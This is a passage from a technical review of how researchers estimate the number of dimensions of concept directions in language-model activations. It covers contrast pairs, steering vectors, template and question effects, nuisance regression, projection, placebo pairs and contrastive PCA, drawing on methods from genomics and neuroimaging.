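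Although the seven vectors have equal average effects, their template-specific parts probably affect individual answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account of the work, reports that the effects of different prompt types often correlated above 0.8 across datasets. Across individual samples, the correlations were much more mixed, and the type with only worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. If only a shared direction mattered, all the vectors should work on roughly the same samples. Braun interprets the vectors as different linear approximations of one non-linear behaviour. The results fit this interpretation, but they would also fit vectors that combine a shared behaviour with unrelated effects of the prompt.

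Braun also found that instructions made the difference vectors agree more closely. For the unfilled types with an instruction, ten samples were enough for most datasets to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the full-data vector. With only a filled answer, most datasets needed about 150. He attributes the agreement to better elicitation of the behaviour. But if a dataset has one pair of instructions, the difference between them is the same for every question, and this alone would make the vectors agree. The instructions did not clearly improve steering, which is consistent with much of the agreement coming from the template.

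The experiments cover one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions. They show that, at least in this setting, the choice of template can drastically change the estimated direction, but they don't identify which part of each direction belongs to the behaviour.

### Granularity

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses five templates and 100 questions for each of 20 concepts, from hedging and sycophancy to constant mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-5 wrote the instructions and questions from a definition of each concept. The design gives 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer of three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

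They scale every difference vector to unit length and compute two averages at each layer. The alignment $\mathcal{A}$ is the average cosine similarity between any two of the 500 vectors. The within-question similarity $\gamma$ is the average for two vectors that share a question, which always come from different templates. The granularity of a concept is the ratio

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\gamma}{\mathcal{A}}$$

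averaged over layers. The definition uses activations at the last token of the prompt, while the steering vectors come from averages over the reply.

The project's web page, *Concept definitions*, describes values near 1 as a sign that the direction is stable across questions, and larger values as a sign that it rotates. The decomposition shows what else affects the ratio. Let $V_a$ and $V_b$ be the average squared lengths of the template and question effects. Two vectors for the same question share $m$ and $b_q$. Of all possible combinations of two vectors, about a fifth share a template, and under 1 per cent share a question. This gives approximately

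$$\mathcal{G} \approx \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2 + V_b}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + 0.2\,V_a}$$

Granularity falls below 1 when the template effects are more than five times as large as the question effects. In Gemma 3 27B, 10 of the 20 concepts had values below 1, and hallucination had the lowest, at 0.73. A value near 1 can therefore mean that the direction is stable, or that large template effects offset moderate question effects. Nor does a value of 1 determine the number of dimensions. If $\gamma$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are both 0.4, granularity is exactly 1, but the mean direction accounts for only 40 per cent of the total squared length.

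Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each steering vector, and scored the replies on how strongly they expressed the concept and how coherent they were. Granularity had a correlation of $-0.46$ with the best score, so concepts with higher granularity tended to be harder to steer. They also tended to need more trials to reach 95 per cent of their best score, with a Pearson correlation of 0.44 reported in the abstract and a Spearman correlation of 0.37 in the main text. The relation between granularity and the best score also holds within each model, where the published values give rank correlations of roughly $-0.4$ to $-0.5$, but it leaves most of the variation between concepts unexplained.

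GRACE, the workflow that Robertson and colleagues build on these measures, uses stored activations to decide how to construct a steering vector and where to apply it. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2. Three checks deal with more specific problems:

- If the lengths of the difference vectors vary widely, the researcher scales them to unit length before averaging. For the Golden Gate concept in Gemma 3 27B, where a few vectors were about ten times as long as the rest, this raised the score by 6.5 points out of 100.
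- If some templates disagree with the others, the researcher averages only the largest group with mutual cosine similarities above 0.7, provided that a small pilot test supports the change. The pilot selected 6 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, with a largest gain of 3.2 points.
- If alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment over the reply peak at different layers, the researcher searches the best layers for both. In the clearest case, this recovered a loss of 9.1 points.

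The check on vector length also matters for counting dimensions, because an SVD gives a vector ten times as long as the others as much weight as a hundred of them.

Removing templates that disagree is harder to justify before a dimension count, because selecting for agreement itself tends to lower the count. The reduction may be small, since five template vectors with mutual similarities of exactly 0.7 would still give four dimensions by the 90 per cent rule. Which templates disagree also depends on the model. For hallucination, two of the five templates disagreed with the rest in Gemma 2 2B, and leaving them out helped steering. In Gemma 3 27B, a different two disagreed, and leaving those out made steering slightly worse.

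### Removable and persistent disagreement

Robertson and colleagues treat disagreement between templates as removable estimation error, and rotation across questions as a persistent property of the concept. Much of their evidence comes from an analysis of variance, which splits the variation around the mean into the same parts as the decomposition above. Averaged over models, concepts and layers, templates accounted for 16 per cent of this variation, questions for 42 per cent and their interaction for 42 per cent.

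These shares need adjustment before we can use them to draw conclusions about dimensions. In a table of pure noise with five templates and 100 questions, the question part would have about 20 per cent of the variance and the template part less than 1 per cent, because there are more questions. After correcting for the remainder's contribution to the averages, the shares are roughly 19 per cent for templates, 30 per cent for questions and 51 per cent for the remainder.

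The original 16 per cent for templates is also spread over no more than four directions, so they average at least 4 per cent each. The question part can occupy 99 directions, averaging 0.4 per cent each, and the interaction can occupy 396, averaging 0.1 per cent. If the question effects are spread widely, the template directions will stand out in the spectrum even though their total is the smallest. Rules that select strong directions will tend to count templates, while a variance threshold will mostly count weak interactions and noise.

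Robertson and colleagues then tested three other ways to construct the steering vector, using eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Reweighting the templates changed the score by only 0.1 points, and the new vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Leaving out the template with the largest interaction lowered the score by 0.7 points. These results suggest that the mean contained little removable error, at least for those concepts. Template directions could still matter for the count, because the mean can be good even when the rank is high.

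The third vector was the main direction of variation among the question averages. Robertson and colleagues centred these averages first, which removed the mean difference, and the resulting vector had a similarity of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the usual steering vector. Steering with it lowered the score by 18.8 points, and they conclude that no single vector can overcome the question effect. But a direction that excludes the shared effect would be expected to steer poorly. A more informative test would add each question's own deviation to the mean and check whether steering improves on similar new questions. The paper suggests such context-specific vectors as future work.

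Comparing the models gives better evidence that the question effect is persistent. Concepts with a large question effect in one model tended to have a large one in the others, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.87. Humour and sycophancy depended strongly on the question in all three models, while hallucination and moralizing were more stable. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model, but it could still be an accident of the prompts, because all three models appear to have received the same GPT-5 prompts and questions.

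The analysis of variance also used activations averaged over the replies, unlike the definition of granularity. When a reply brings up the Golden Gate Bridge, it displaces talk of whatever the question was about, such as cooking or taxes. The difference vector would then change direction from question to question even if the model represented the bridge in the same way each time. This variation would persist with more templates, but that alone doesn't make it part of the concept.

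### Three datasets, three directions

Pooling datasets has much the same effect as adding templates. The moral subspace that Reblitz-Richardson used instead of the 385-dimensional one has one direction for each of three datasets, so its rank could not exceed three, and would have been lower only if one direction had been an exact combination of the others, which practically never happens with real estimates. A fourth dataset would almost certainly have raised the rank to four. Reblitz-Richardson justifies the construction by the variety of moral content it covers, not by the number of its dimensions.

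The three directions partly overlap. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-3 model, projecting each direction onto the span of the other two preserved between 0.52 and 0.64 of its length, compared with the 0.02 expected for an unrelated random direction. The shared part makes up 27 to 41 per cent of each direction's squared length, so most of each direction is specific to its dataset.

Some of the dataset-specific part may be moral. Stories about helpful or harmful actions, fables about greed and everyday judgements of honesty may well involve different moral considerations. But the datasets also differ in style. The paper's illustrative pairs include third-person stories about people, fables about animals and first-person statements. Matching style within each pair doesn't remove the interaction between style and moral content, or any other difference between the two versions that is typical of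 the dataset. In the illustrative fable, for example, the moral version has 27 words and the neutral one has 17, while both versions of the cyclist story have 15. If the datasets follow this pattern, length alone would help separate their directions.

The paper's controls suggest a similar problem. A direction for the speaker's persona had 0.51 of its length in the moral subspace, almost as much as the lowest-scoring moral direction. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats persona as related to morality rather than as a clean non-moral control. The moral directions may also contain some of the speaker's voice.

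The transfer results partly rule out the objection about style. Across 25 training checkpoints, transfer between the datasets gave an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen moral text scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one) of about 1.0. A signal specific to one dataset's style could not transfer this well. Paraphrasing the texts also made little difference to accuracy, so the model was probably not just recognizing memorized wording. Accuracy on the original texts and their paraphrases was 66.7 and 67.7 per cent for Moral Stories, 96.7 per cent on both for the fables, and 70.1 and 76.1 per cent for held-out texts from ETHICS.

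However, good transfer is evidence for one shared direction, not three separate ones. If a classifier trained on one dataset separates moral from neutral texts almost perfectly in another, the part the datasets share is enough for the task. Transfer doesn't show whether the dataset-specific parts represent different kinds of morality or different kinds of text. Paraphrases can't settle this, because a paraphrased fable is still a fable. A difference unrelated to morality would also transfer if all three datasets shared it, for instance if their moral texts more often described a conflict.

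A researcher could separate content from style by writing each moral situation, of every kind, as a third-person story, a fable and a first-person statement, each with a neutral counterpart in the same style. The two-way decomposition would then apply, with styles in place of templates and situations in place of questions. The three directions would vary with the style if they came from style, and with the situation if they represented different kinds of moral content.

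## What nuisance regression and projection remove

Crossing styles with situations requires new prompts, but nuisance regression can use existing ones. A researcher measures how the two texts in each pair differ, estimates how those differences affect the activations, and subtracts the estimate. This can lower an inflated dimension count, but it removes only the effects of differences that the researcher measures and that vary from pair to pair.

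### Fitting and subtracting

The regression applies the additive model to the whole difference matrix:

$$D = \mathbf{1}m^\top + ZB + E$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $N$ ones. The intercept $m$ is the difference vector expected for a pair with no measured nuisance difference. $Z$ has one row per pair and one column for each of the $q$ nuisance differences. Row $k$ of $B$ is the shift in activation that one unit of difference $k$ produces; in the single-pair model, these shifts were the columns of $B$. $E$ is the remainder.

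1. For each pair, record the nuisance differences, always as the positive text minus the negative text.
2. Divide the pairs into a fitting set and a held-out set, keeping pairs that share a question together.
3. Estimate $m$ and $B$ on the fitting set by least squares.
4. In the held-out set, subtract $Z\hat B$ from the difference vectors and leave $m$ in place.
5. Compute the uncentred spectrum of the corrected held-out pairs, and compare it with the spectrum of the same pairs before correction.

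Token count is already a number, so it is easy to record. Each topic gets its own column, with $+1$ if only the positive text is about that topic, $-1$ if only the negative text is, and $0$ otherwise. Each row then adds up to zero, so one column is redundant and ten topics need only nine columns.

A template made of two opposing instructions can enter the regression only as a label. Software often codes labels by treating one template as the reference, which makes $m$ the average difference for that template alone, including its faults. If the label columns instead sum to zero across templates, $m$ is the average difference over all of them, which preserves the benefit of having several.

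Lexical overlap, the proportion of words the two texts share, is less suitable as a regressor. Swapping the texts reverses the difference vector but leaves the overlap unchanged. Low overlap may predict a long difference vector, but it predicts little about its direction, so regression on overlap removes little of the variation due to loose wording. Overlap is more useful for dividing the pairs into two groups and comparing their spectra.

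*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes a simpler check to run before any regression. The researcher correlates the difference vectors' projections onto the leading directions with the changes in length, sentiment, topic scores and perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text). A strong correlation suggests that a direction partly encodes the nuisance. The paper does not test the check experimentally, but running it takes almost no effort.

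### The intercept and the rank

The regression has to keep the intercept because it contains the concept. The earlier pairs, with length gaps of 0, 10 and 20 tokens, had difference vectors $(2,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,2)$, with the concept along the first axis and length along the second. Small changes in the procedure give very different results for these pairs.

| Procedure | Corrected difference vectors |
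|---|---|
| Fit $m$ and $B$, subtract $ZB$ | (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) |
| Fit $m$ and $B$, subtract both | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) |
| Fit $B$ without an intercept, subtract $ZB$ | (2, 0), (0.8, 0), (−0.4, 0) |
| Centre the gaps first, then fit both and subtract $ZB$ | (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, 1) |

Only the first procedure recovers the concept. Subtracting the intercept removes the concept, just as centring does in PCA. Fitting without an intercept attributes part of the concept to length and reverses the concept's sign in the third pair. Centring the length gaps removes the variation in length but leaves the effect of the average ten-token gap in the concept direction.

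Reusing code from other fields can easily introduce these errors. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, a study of magnetic recordings of brain activity, subtracts the intercept along with the fitted confounds. This is harmless in that study because the analysis compares trials and the intercept is the same in every trial. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* standardises the confounds before fitting, which is also reasonable for decoding. With difference vectors, however, standardising the confounds changes $m$ from the difference at zero gap to the difference at the average gap.

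The subtracted matrix is the product of a matrix with $q$ columns and a matrix with $q$ rows, so its rank is at most $q$, and subtracting it lowers the rank of the difference matrix by at most $q$. One column for length therefore removes at most one direction, even if length affects the activations in several.

### Length and topic in the worked example

In the example with seven directions, the concept contributes 9 units of variance, length contributes 4, and five topic features contribute 1 each. A researcher can't observe the model's length feature but can count words. If the word count correlates at 0.9 with that feature, regression removes $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of the feature's variance and leaves $0.19 \times 4 = 0.76$ units. The table also shows the result when the researcher has equally good measures of the topic features, assuming enough pairs to estimate $B$ accurately.

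| Measured differences | Spectrum | 90% rule | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 4, five at 1 | 6 | 3.18 | 4.41 |
| Length | 9, 0.76, five at 1 | 6 | 2.52 | 3.92 |
| Topics | 9, 4, five at 0.19 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.54 |
| Length and topics | 9, 0.76, five at 0.19 | 2 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

Regressing out length lowers the participation ratio from 3.18 to 2.52, but the 90 per cent count stays at 6 because the concept and four topic directions together account for only 13 of the remaining total variance of 14.76, short of the 13.28 needed. A perfect measure of length would lower the count only to 5. The count would fall to 1 only if every measure had a correlation of at least 0.943 with its feature.

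Removing a dominant nuisance can raise the count, just as matching can. If length contributed 40 units at the start, regression on the same word count would leave 7.6 of them, and the 90 per cent count would rise from 2 to 5.

### Constant and nearly constant gaps

If every positive text is exactly ten tokens longer than its partner, the length column in $Z$ is ten times the column of ones. Least squares can't divide their joint effect between length and the concept, so software will either drop a column or choose a division arbitrarily. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, gives a unique answer, but it assigns the whole effect to the concept if the penalty applies to $B$ and not to $m$.

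Gaps that hardly vary are almost as bad. With equal numbers of pairs at 9, 10 and 11 tokens, the regression must estimate a slope over a range of two tokens and extend it ten tokens back to zero. The sampling variance of the intercept is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1+\frac{\bar z^2}{s_z^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\bar z$ the average gap and $s_z^2$ its variance. With an average of 10 and a variance of 2/3, the factor in brackets is 151, so the standard error is about twelve times as large as for gaps that average zero.

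Genomics has a well-documented version of this problem. Measurements of gene activity vary with the laboratory, the equipment and the day, as well as with the disease or treatment. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data...*, give the example of a laboratory that processes all treated samples on one day and all untreated samples on the next. Removing the difference between the days also removes the effect of the treatment.

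Jacob and colleagues simulated data with 100 samples and 10,000 genes and measured the squared error relative to the correctly cleaned data. When the unwanted factors were nearly independent of the factors of interest, ordinary regression on the unwanted factors lowered the error from 0.67 to 0.17. When the two sets of factors were identical, regression only lowered it from 0.68 to 0.67, because the data went from having too much variation along the shared direction to having too little. Ridge regression, which removes less, gave errors of 0.23 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. Jacob and colleagues assumed that the factor of interest was unknown, so their regression had no term for it. With contrast pairs, the intercept can serve as that term, but it doesn't help when the nuisance difference is also constant.

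### Overfitting and held-out pairs

Least squares also fits chance patterns. Suppose a researcher has 50 pairs and records 20 nuisance differences that have no effect on the activations. On average, the regression still removes 20/49, or 41 per cent, of the variation around the mean in the pairs used for fitting. With 49 linearly independent nuisance columns, it removes everything except the intercept. The corrected matrix then has rank one even if the columns are random numbers, so this seemingly perfect result is not evidence that the correction worked.

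On held-out pairs, the effect is the opposite. For normally distributed nuisance differences, subtracting the useless predictions increases the variance along each direction by a factor of about

$$1 + \frac{q}{N-q-2}$$

which is 1.71 for 50 fitting pairs and 20 columns. For 500 fitting pairs and 15 columns, it is only 1.03.

Researchers who decode brain scans, which means predicting a label from a pattern of measurements, met this problem earlier. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tried to predict gender from structural scans without relying on brain size, which is about 15 per cent larger in men on average. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before training and testing the decoder, it performed worse than it should have, and in some scenarios significantly below chance. This bias disappeared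 when they fitted the regression separately in each round of cross-validation. They attribute the bias to whole-dataset regression leaving less signal in the data than chance alone would produce.

*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* also concludes that the nuisance regression should be fitted on training data only. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes memories of people and places, applies this procedure to name length, a nuisance much like prompt length. The researchers couldn't control the lengths of the names in advance, so they estimated the effect of length on brain activity in the training data and removed it from both the training and test data.

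In a dimension count, the nearest equivalent of below-chance accuracy is a count that is too low in the pairs used for fitting. The match is inexact because counting dimensions doesn't involve predicting a label. Shuffling the rows of $Z$ and repeating the fit shows how much fitting alone lowers the count.

Snoek and colleagues also tested counterbalancing, selecting people so that brain size no longer correlated with gender. This made performance look too good because it tended to discard the people who were hardest to classify. Discarding badly matched contrast pairs could similarly leave an unrepresentative set, for instance by removing topics where the concept is hard to express briefly.

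Regression can also introduce nuisance variation. After correction, a held-out difference vector still contains $z_i(B-\hat B)$, where $z_i$ is the pair's row in $Z$. If length has no effect on some coordinates but their estimated coefficients are not exactly zero, the subtraction adds a length difference to those coordinates. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a possible case of this. Removing sex, age and education from the inputs should have made predictions worse, but it made them slightly better. The paper infers that the correction itself introduced information about the three variables. It cites Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), *Confound-leakage*, which found that this happens mainly when the confounds correlate strongly with the target and the model has many inputs. The difference in accuracy was small, so the case is suggestive at most, but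 activations with thousands of coordinates do meet the second condition.

### Controlling for a consequence of the concept

A nuisance measure may depend on the concept. Suppose stronger politeness makes a text longer, but length itself has no effect on the activations. Suppose also that 8 of the concept's contribution of 9 comes from its average strength and 1 from variation in strength. The positive texts are 20 tokens longer on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the length gap has a correlation of 0.9 with the strength of politeness.

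No correction is needed here. But larger length gaps predict larger differences along the politeness direction, so the regression treats those differences as effects of length. Subtracting the fitted effect lowers the average strength from 2.83 to 1.03 and the concept's contribution from 9 to 1.25. If the researcher centres the gaps first, the subtraction removes only variation around the average, and the contribution falls only to 8.19.

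Regressing out raw gaps can therefore remove much of the concept, while regressing out centred gaps retains any nuisance effect of the average gap. Reporting the spectrum for both shows how much the result depends on this choice. More generally, as Sood explains in causal terms, controlling for a variable blocks any part of an effect that runs through it. Many of the steering vectors that Ong and colleagues studied made replies more elaborate. Elaboration is difficult to handle because expected reply length measures it fairly directly, so regressing out expected length from pairs about giving examples would remove part of the concept itself.

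### Unmeasured and non-linear effects

Regression removes only the differences recorded in $Z$ and the parts of other differences that correlate with them. In the formality prompts about quarterly performance, token counts and topic labels don't record that one text is an email and the other a message to a friend. A low residual correlation with length is therefore no evidence that medium and recipient don't inflate the estimated dimensionality.

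A measured difference may also have a non-linear effect. Suppose equal numbers of pairs have length gaps of $-10$, $0$ and $10$ tokens, and a gap of either sign shifts the activation by 1 along a third axis. The straight line that best fits this effect is flat, so regression removes nothing, even though length explains the shift completely. Adding a column for the squared gap fixes this case. But squares, products and separate slopes for each topic soon add up to dozens of columns, and the regression can again fit chance patterns.

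A column's effect also depends on whether it records a difference between the two texts or something they share. If both texts are about cooking, the topic difference is zero, but a researcher could still add the pair's topic as a label. Regression would then remove the variation in the concept's direction across topics. It can't show whether that variation was a facet of the concept, because that depends on how the concept is defined.

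### Placebo pairs

The two texts in a placebo pair share a concept label but differ in nuisance features. For formality, they might be a long and a short formal email on the same subject, or a long and a short casual message. The difference vectors of such pairs contain the effect of length without that of formality, whereas contrast pairs with a constant length gap cannot separate the two effects.

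The researcher estimates $B$ from the placebo pairs alone, then subtracts the estimated effect from the difference vectors of the contrast pairs. The fit needs no intercept because the order of the two texts in a placebo pair is arbitrary. For example, if every contrast pair has a ten-token gap and a difference vector of $(2,1)$, and the placebo pairs show a shift of $(0,0.1)$ per token, subtracting ten times that shift gives $(2,0)$. The correction assumes that length has the same effect in both kinds of pair. Estimating $B$ separately from the formal and the casual placebo pairs partly tests this assumption, since different estimates would mean that length interacts with formality.

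Genomics researchers use replicate samples in the same way. A laboratory measures the same tissue twice under different conditions, so the difference between the measurements contains only unwanted variation. In simulations by Jacob and colleagues, a correction based on ten such pairs gave an error of 0.32 when the unwanted factors were nearly independent of the factors of interest and 0.30 when they were identical. Ordinary regression had a lower error in the first case but a much higher one in the second. The correction worked even when the factors were fully confounded in the main samples because the simulation varied the unwanted factors within each pair.

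Real replicates often lack the variation that a correction needs to remove. According to *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies*, a correction based on replicates removes only the unwanted variation that appears among them, and fails when the effect of interest coincides perfectly with the processing batch. Similarly, placebo pairs that differ only in length show nothing about the effects of medium or recipient. However, writing new prompts is easier than collecting new tissue samples.

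*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It gives a model the same input under different instructions, such as to answer Yes or No, True or False, A or B, or in a sentence, and subtracts the activations. An SVD of the centred differences gives the directions that recur across inputs. The number kept depends on how well two halves of the data agree, and the median was eight. A change of answer format may therefore add several directions to a set of contrast pairs, although some of the eight could come from negated questions, which the estimation also included. Centring may remove the average shift between formats, so anyone using such pairs to correct for a constant difference should keep the mean.

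*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) tests probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from activations, using edits meant to change only a nuisance attribute. In three of four settings, probes with statistically equivalent accuracy differed up to several-fold in their sensitivity to the nuisance. More accurate probes tended to be more sensitive in some settings and less sensitive in others. A corrected direction that still classifies well may therefore be just as contaminated as before. Klein measured the scores of individual probes, not the rank of a difference matrix, but the same edits could show whether a second or third direction responds to length when the concept stays fixed.

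### Projection

Regression subtracts the part of each difference vector that the nuisance measures predict. Projection instead deletes whole directions. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the nuisance directions, the corrected matrix is

$$D_{\text{proj}} = D(I-QQ^\top)$$

Projection removes every component along the nuisance directions, whether it came from length, the concept or noise. It therefore removes a constant nuisance difference, and it doesn't require length measurements for the contrast pairs. The directions can come from an SVD of placebo pairs.

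Projection can remove part of the concept if the concept has a component along a nuisance direction. Suppose the concept contributes 9 units, its strength is constant, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the length direction. Regression with an accurate $B$ keeps all 9 units, as long as the length gaps vary. Projecting out the length direction removes 36 per cent of this contribution and leaves 5.76 units. The loss can't be detected from the new spectrum, because nothing remains along the deleted direction.

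The replicate method from genomics first learns the unwanted directions from replicates. It then estimates how strongly each direction is present in a sample, usually using only genes known to be unrelated to the factor of interest. If the second step uses all genes, the method reduces to the projection $D(I-QQ^\top)$. Language models have no coordinates known in advance to be unrelated to formality or refusal, so only the projection carries over, and it can delete part of the concept.

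The analyst must also choose how many directions to remove. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* repeats its analysis with a range of values and judges each by several measures and prior biological knowledge. It finds that the method is generally, though not always, robust to removing too many. The risk is greater when counting a concept's dimensions, because each unnecessary deletion can remove a real dimension.

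Deleting high-variance directions will change most results somewhat, whatever those directions represent. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore compares its language directions with a random set of directions and with the directions along which the activations vary most, found without language labels. A placebo-based projection needs the same comparison with an equal number of directions. If deleting five high-variance directions lowers the count as much as deleting five length directions, the drop is weak evidence that length in particular inflated the count.

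### Earlier methods that use a background or a second concept

Contrastive PCA dates from 2017 and avoids deleting directions outright. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, look for directions with high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset. They take the leading eigenvectors of

$$C_X - \alpha C_Y$$

where $C_X$ and $C_Y$ are the covariance matrices of the target and the background, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily to penalise background variance. At $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary PCA. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the method first projects out every direction in which the background varies. In their demonstration, the target was 5,000 images of a handwritten 0 or 1 on grass. Ordinary PCA picked up the grass, whereas contrastive PCA with other images of grass as the background separated the digits. Images of bicycles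 or sky worked about as well.

With contrast pairs as the target and placebo pairs as the background, the method should suppress length and topic. In the worked example, using the uncentred matrix for the target, the seven values become $9$, $4-4\alpha$ and five values of $1-\alpha$. All seven are positive when $\alpha$ is below 1, but only the concept's value of $9$ is positive when $\alpha$ is 1 or more. If the placebo pairs had half the variance, this threshold would be 2. So although a roughly right background is enough to reveal digits, a count of positive values depends on the background's exact scale.

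Contrastive PCA is better at finding directions than at counting them. With real samples, the number of positive eigenvalues is useless as an estimate of dimensionality. For example, with 500 contrast pairs and 500 placebo pairs in 4,096 dimensions, and enough noise that the 1,000 difference vectors are linearly independent, the contrastive matrix has exactly 500 positive and 500 negative eigenvalues for any finite $\alpha$ above zero. The positive count is then just the number of contrast pairs. Because some eigenvalues are negative, a variance threshold or an entropy rank also can't be used without further choices. Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2021), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, point out that the contrastive matrix need not be a valid covariance matrix, derive an upper limit on $\alpha$ that guarantees a given number of positive eigenvalues, and call the parameter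 difficult to tune.

Another approach estimates the concept and the nuisance together. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) observe that methods for deleting an unwanted concept often delete too much. If cows usually stand on grass, a classifier trained to detect grass may use the cow's horns, and projecting out its direction removes information about the animal. They therefore train two classifiers at once, one for the background and one for the animal, and require their directions to be perpendicular. The algorithm removes these directions and repeats the search. Statistical tests assign each new direction to the animal or the background and determine when to stop.

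This gives separate dimension counts for the concept and the nuisance, which is close to what a study of contrast pairs needs. On three image and text benchmarks, Holstege and colleagues found that the method preserved the main concept better than earlier methods did. But it requires the concept and the nuisance to be perpendicular, so if politeness and length share a component, the method must assign it to one of them, and the count may depend on that assignment. The method also needs examples in which the two labels disagree, such as cows on sand or short polite messages.

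### The planted-topic experiment

Xenos and colleagues tested projection by deliberately contaminating the data. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they grouped the instructions into five topic clusters and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90 per cent of its examples from a single cluster. They compared steering vectors with and without projection.

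The unprojected vector was the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. The projection used a method related to contrastive PCA, which finds the directions in which the target's activations lie far from the common centre while those of other concepts stay close, and keeps only the vector's components along the leading $k$. This method uses concept labels but no topic labels, whereas an oracle used the topic labels to delete the planted topic direction exactly.

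| Steering vector | Training set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unprojected | natural mix | 0.565 |
| Unprojected | skewed | 0.306 |
| Projected | skewed | 0.543 |
| Topic direction deleted by the oracle | skewed | 0.583 |

The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. Skewing the topics lowered the unprojected vector's score by 46 per cent, and projection recovered most of the loss. Cosine similarities also suggest that the topic component caused the loss. In the skewed set, the unprojected vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic accounted for about 72 per cent of its squared length. Projection reduced the similarity to 0.071 and topic's share to half a per cent.

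Some of the improvement may not come from removing the planted topic. The projected vector kept 88 per cent of its score on the natural mix, which implies that it scored about 0.62 on that mix, compared with 0.565 for the unprojected vector. Projection therefore helped even without a planted topic, perhaps by removing milder contamination or noise. Projection also depends on the other concepts' examples varying in topic, because it suppresses only directions in which those examples lie far from the centre.

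The experiment tests whether one direction is contaminated and does not measure rank. Each concept has a single vector before and after projection, and the planted topic mainly tilts that vector, as a constant nuisance difference would. $k$ does not measure the concept's dimensionality either, because Xenos and colleagues chose it for steering performance. For agreeableness, they chose 2 in a Llama model, 1 in a Qwen model and 32 in a Gemma model.

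To test whether regression or projection corrects a dimension count, a researcher could add known topic differences to matched contrast pairs, varying the combination of topics from pair to pair. The researcher would know how many directions the added topics can contribute, and could check whether either method restores the spectrum found for the same concept without them.

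## When an extra direction belongs to the concept

An experimenter who deliberately adds topic differences to a prompt set knows which directions are nuisance variation and would make the dimension count too high if kept. With ordinary prompts, an extra direction may instead be a facet, a direction that varies across pairs and belongs to the concept under its stated definition. Discarding a facet makes the count too low.

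### The argument from nuisance

A researcher who discards an extra direction usually relies on three premises:

1. The direction varies from pair to pair.
2. It tracks a feature that is not part of the concept's definition.
3. It vanishes when the researcher controls for that feature.

The researcher then concludes that the direction is not part of the concept.

The fact that a direction varies across pairs is almost no evidence that it lies outside the concept, because a concept's facets vary too. A set of pairs about fear may include fear of heights and fear of embarrassment, and a model may represent the two differently. A direction's rank in the spectrum is not a reliable guide either. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, searched for directions along which the two members of a pair take opposite values. One of their datasets was COPA, which asks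 which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The strongest direction predicted the right answer only 53 per cent of the time and seemed to track whether the answer described a good or a bad event. The second direction predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, so keeping only the strongest would have discarded the direction that better matched the concept.

Whether a feature belongs to a concept depends on how the concept is defined. Naowarat and colleagues define a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable, such as two genders or 28 professions. This definition is precise, but it makes the number of directions depend on which labels the researcher chooses, because the averages of $c$ classes can differ along at most $c-1$ directions.

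The number of directions found for truth can depend on the labels. With only two labels, the average true statement and the average false one differ along a single line. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used classifiers with more than two classes and obtained separate directions for "is true" and "is false". If falsehood were the opposite of truth, the two directions would lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1. The measured values were 1.73 for one type of classifier and 1.93 for another, so the directions are not opposites. But two unrelated directions would also have an effective rank near 2, so these values don't show that both directions belong to one two-dimensional concept.

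A researcher can also broaden the definition of a concept after seeing the spectrum until every direction counts as a facet, so the researcher has to define the concept before counting directions.

The premise about control has a similar weakness. Controlling for a consequence of the concept can remove part of the concept, as matching text length can when the concept is politeness. Even without that error, holding a feature constant removes the variation it causes, whether or not the feature belongs to the concept. If every contrast pair is about fear of heights, the directions that separate kinds of fear disappear. Their disappearance shows that they depended on differences between kinds of fear, which may still be part of the concept.

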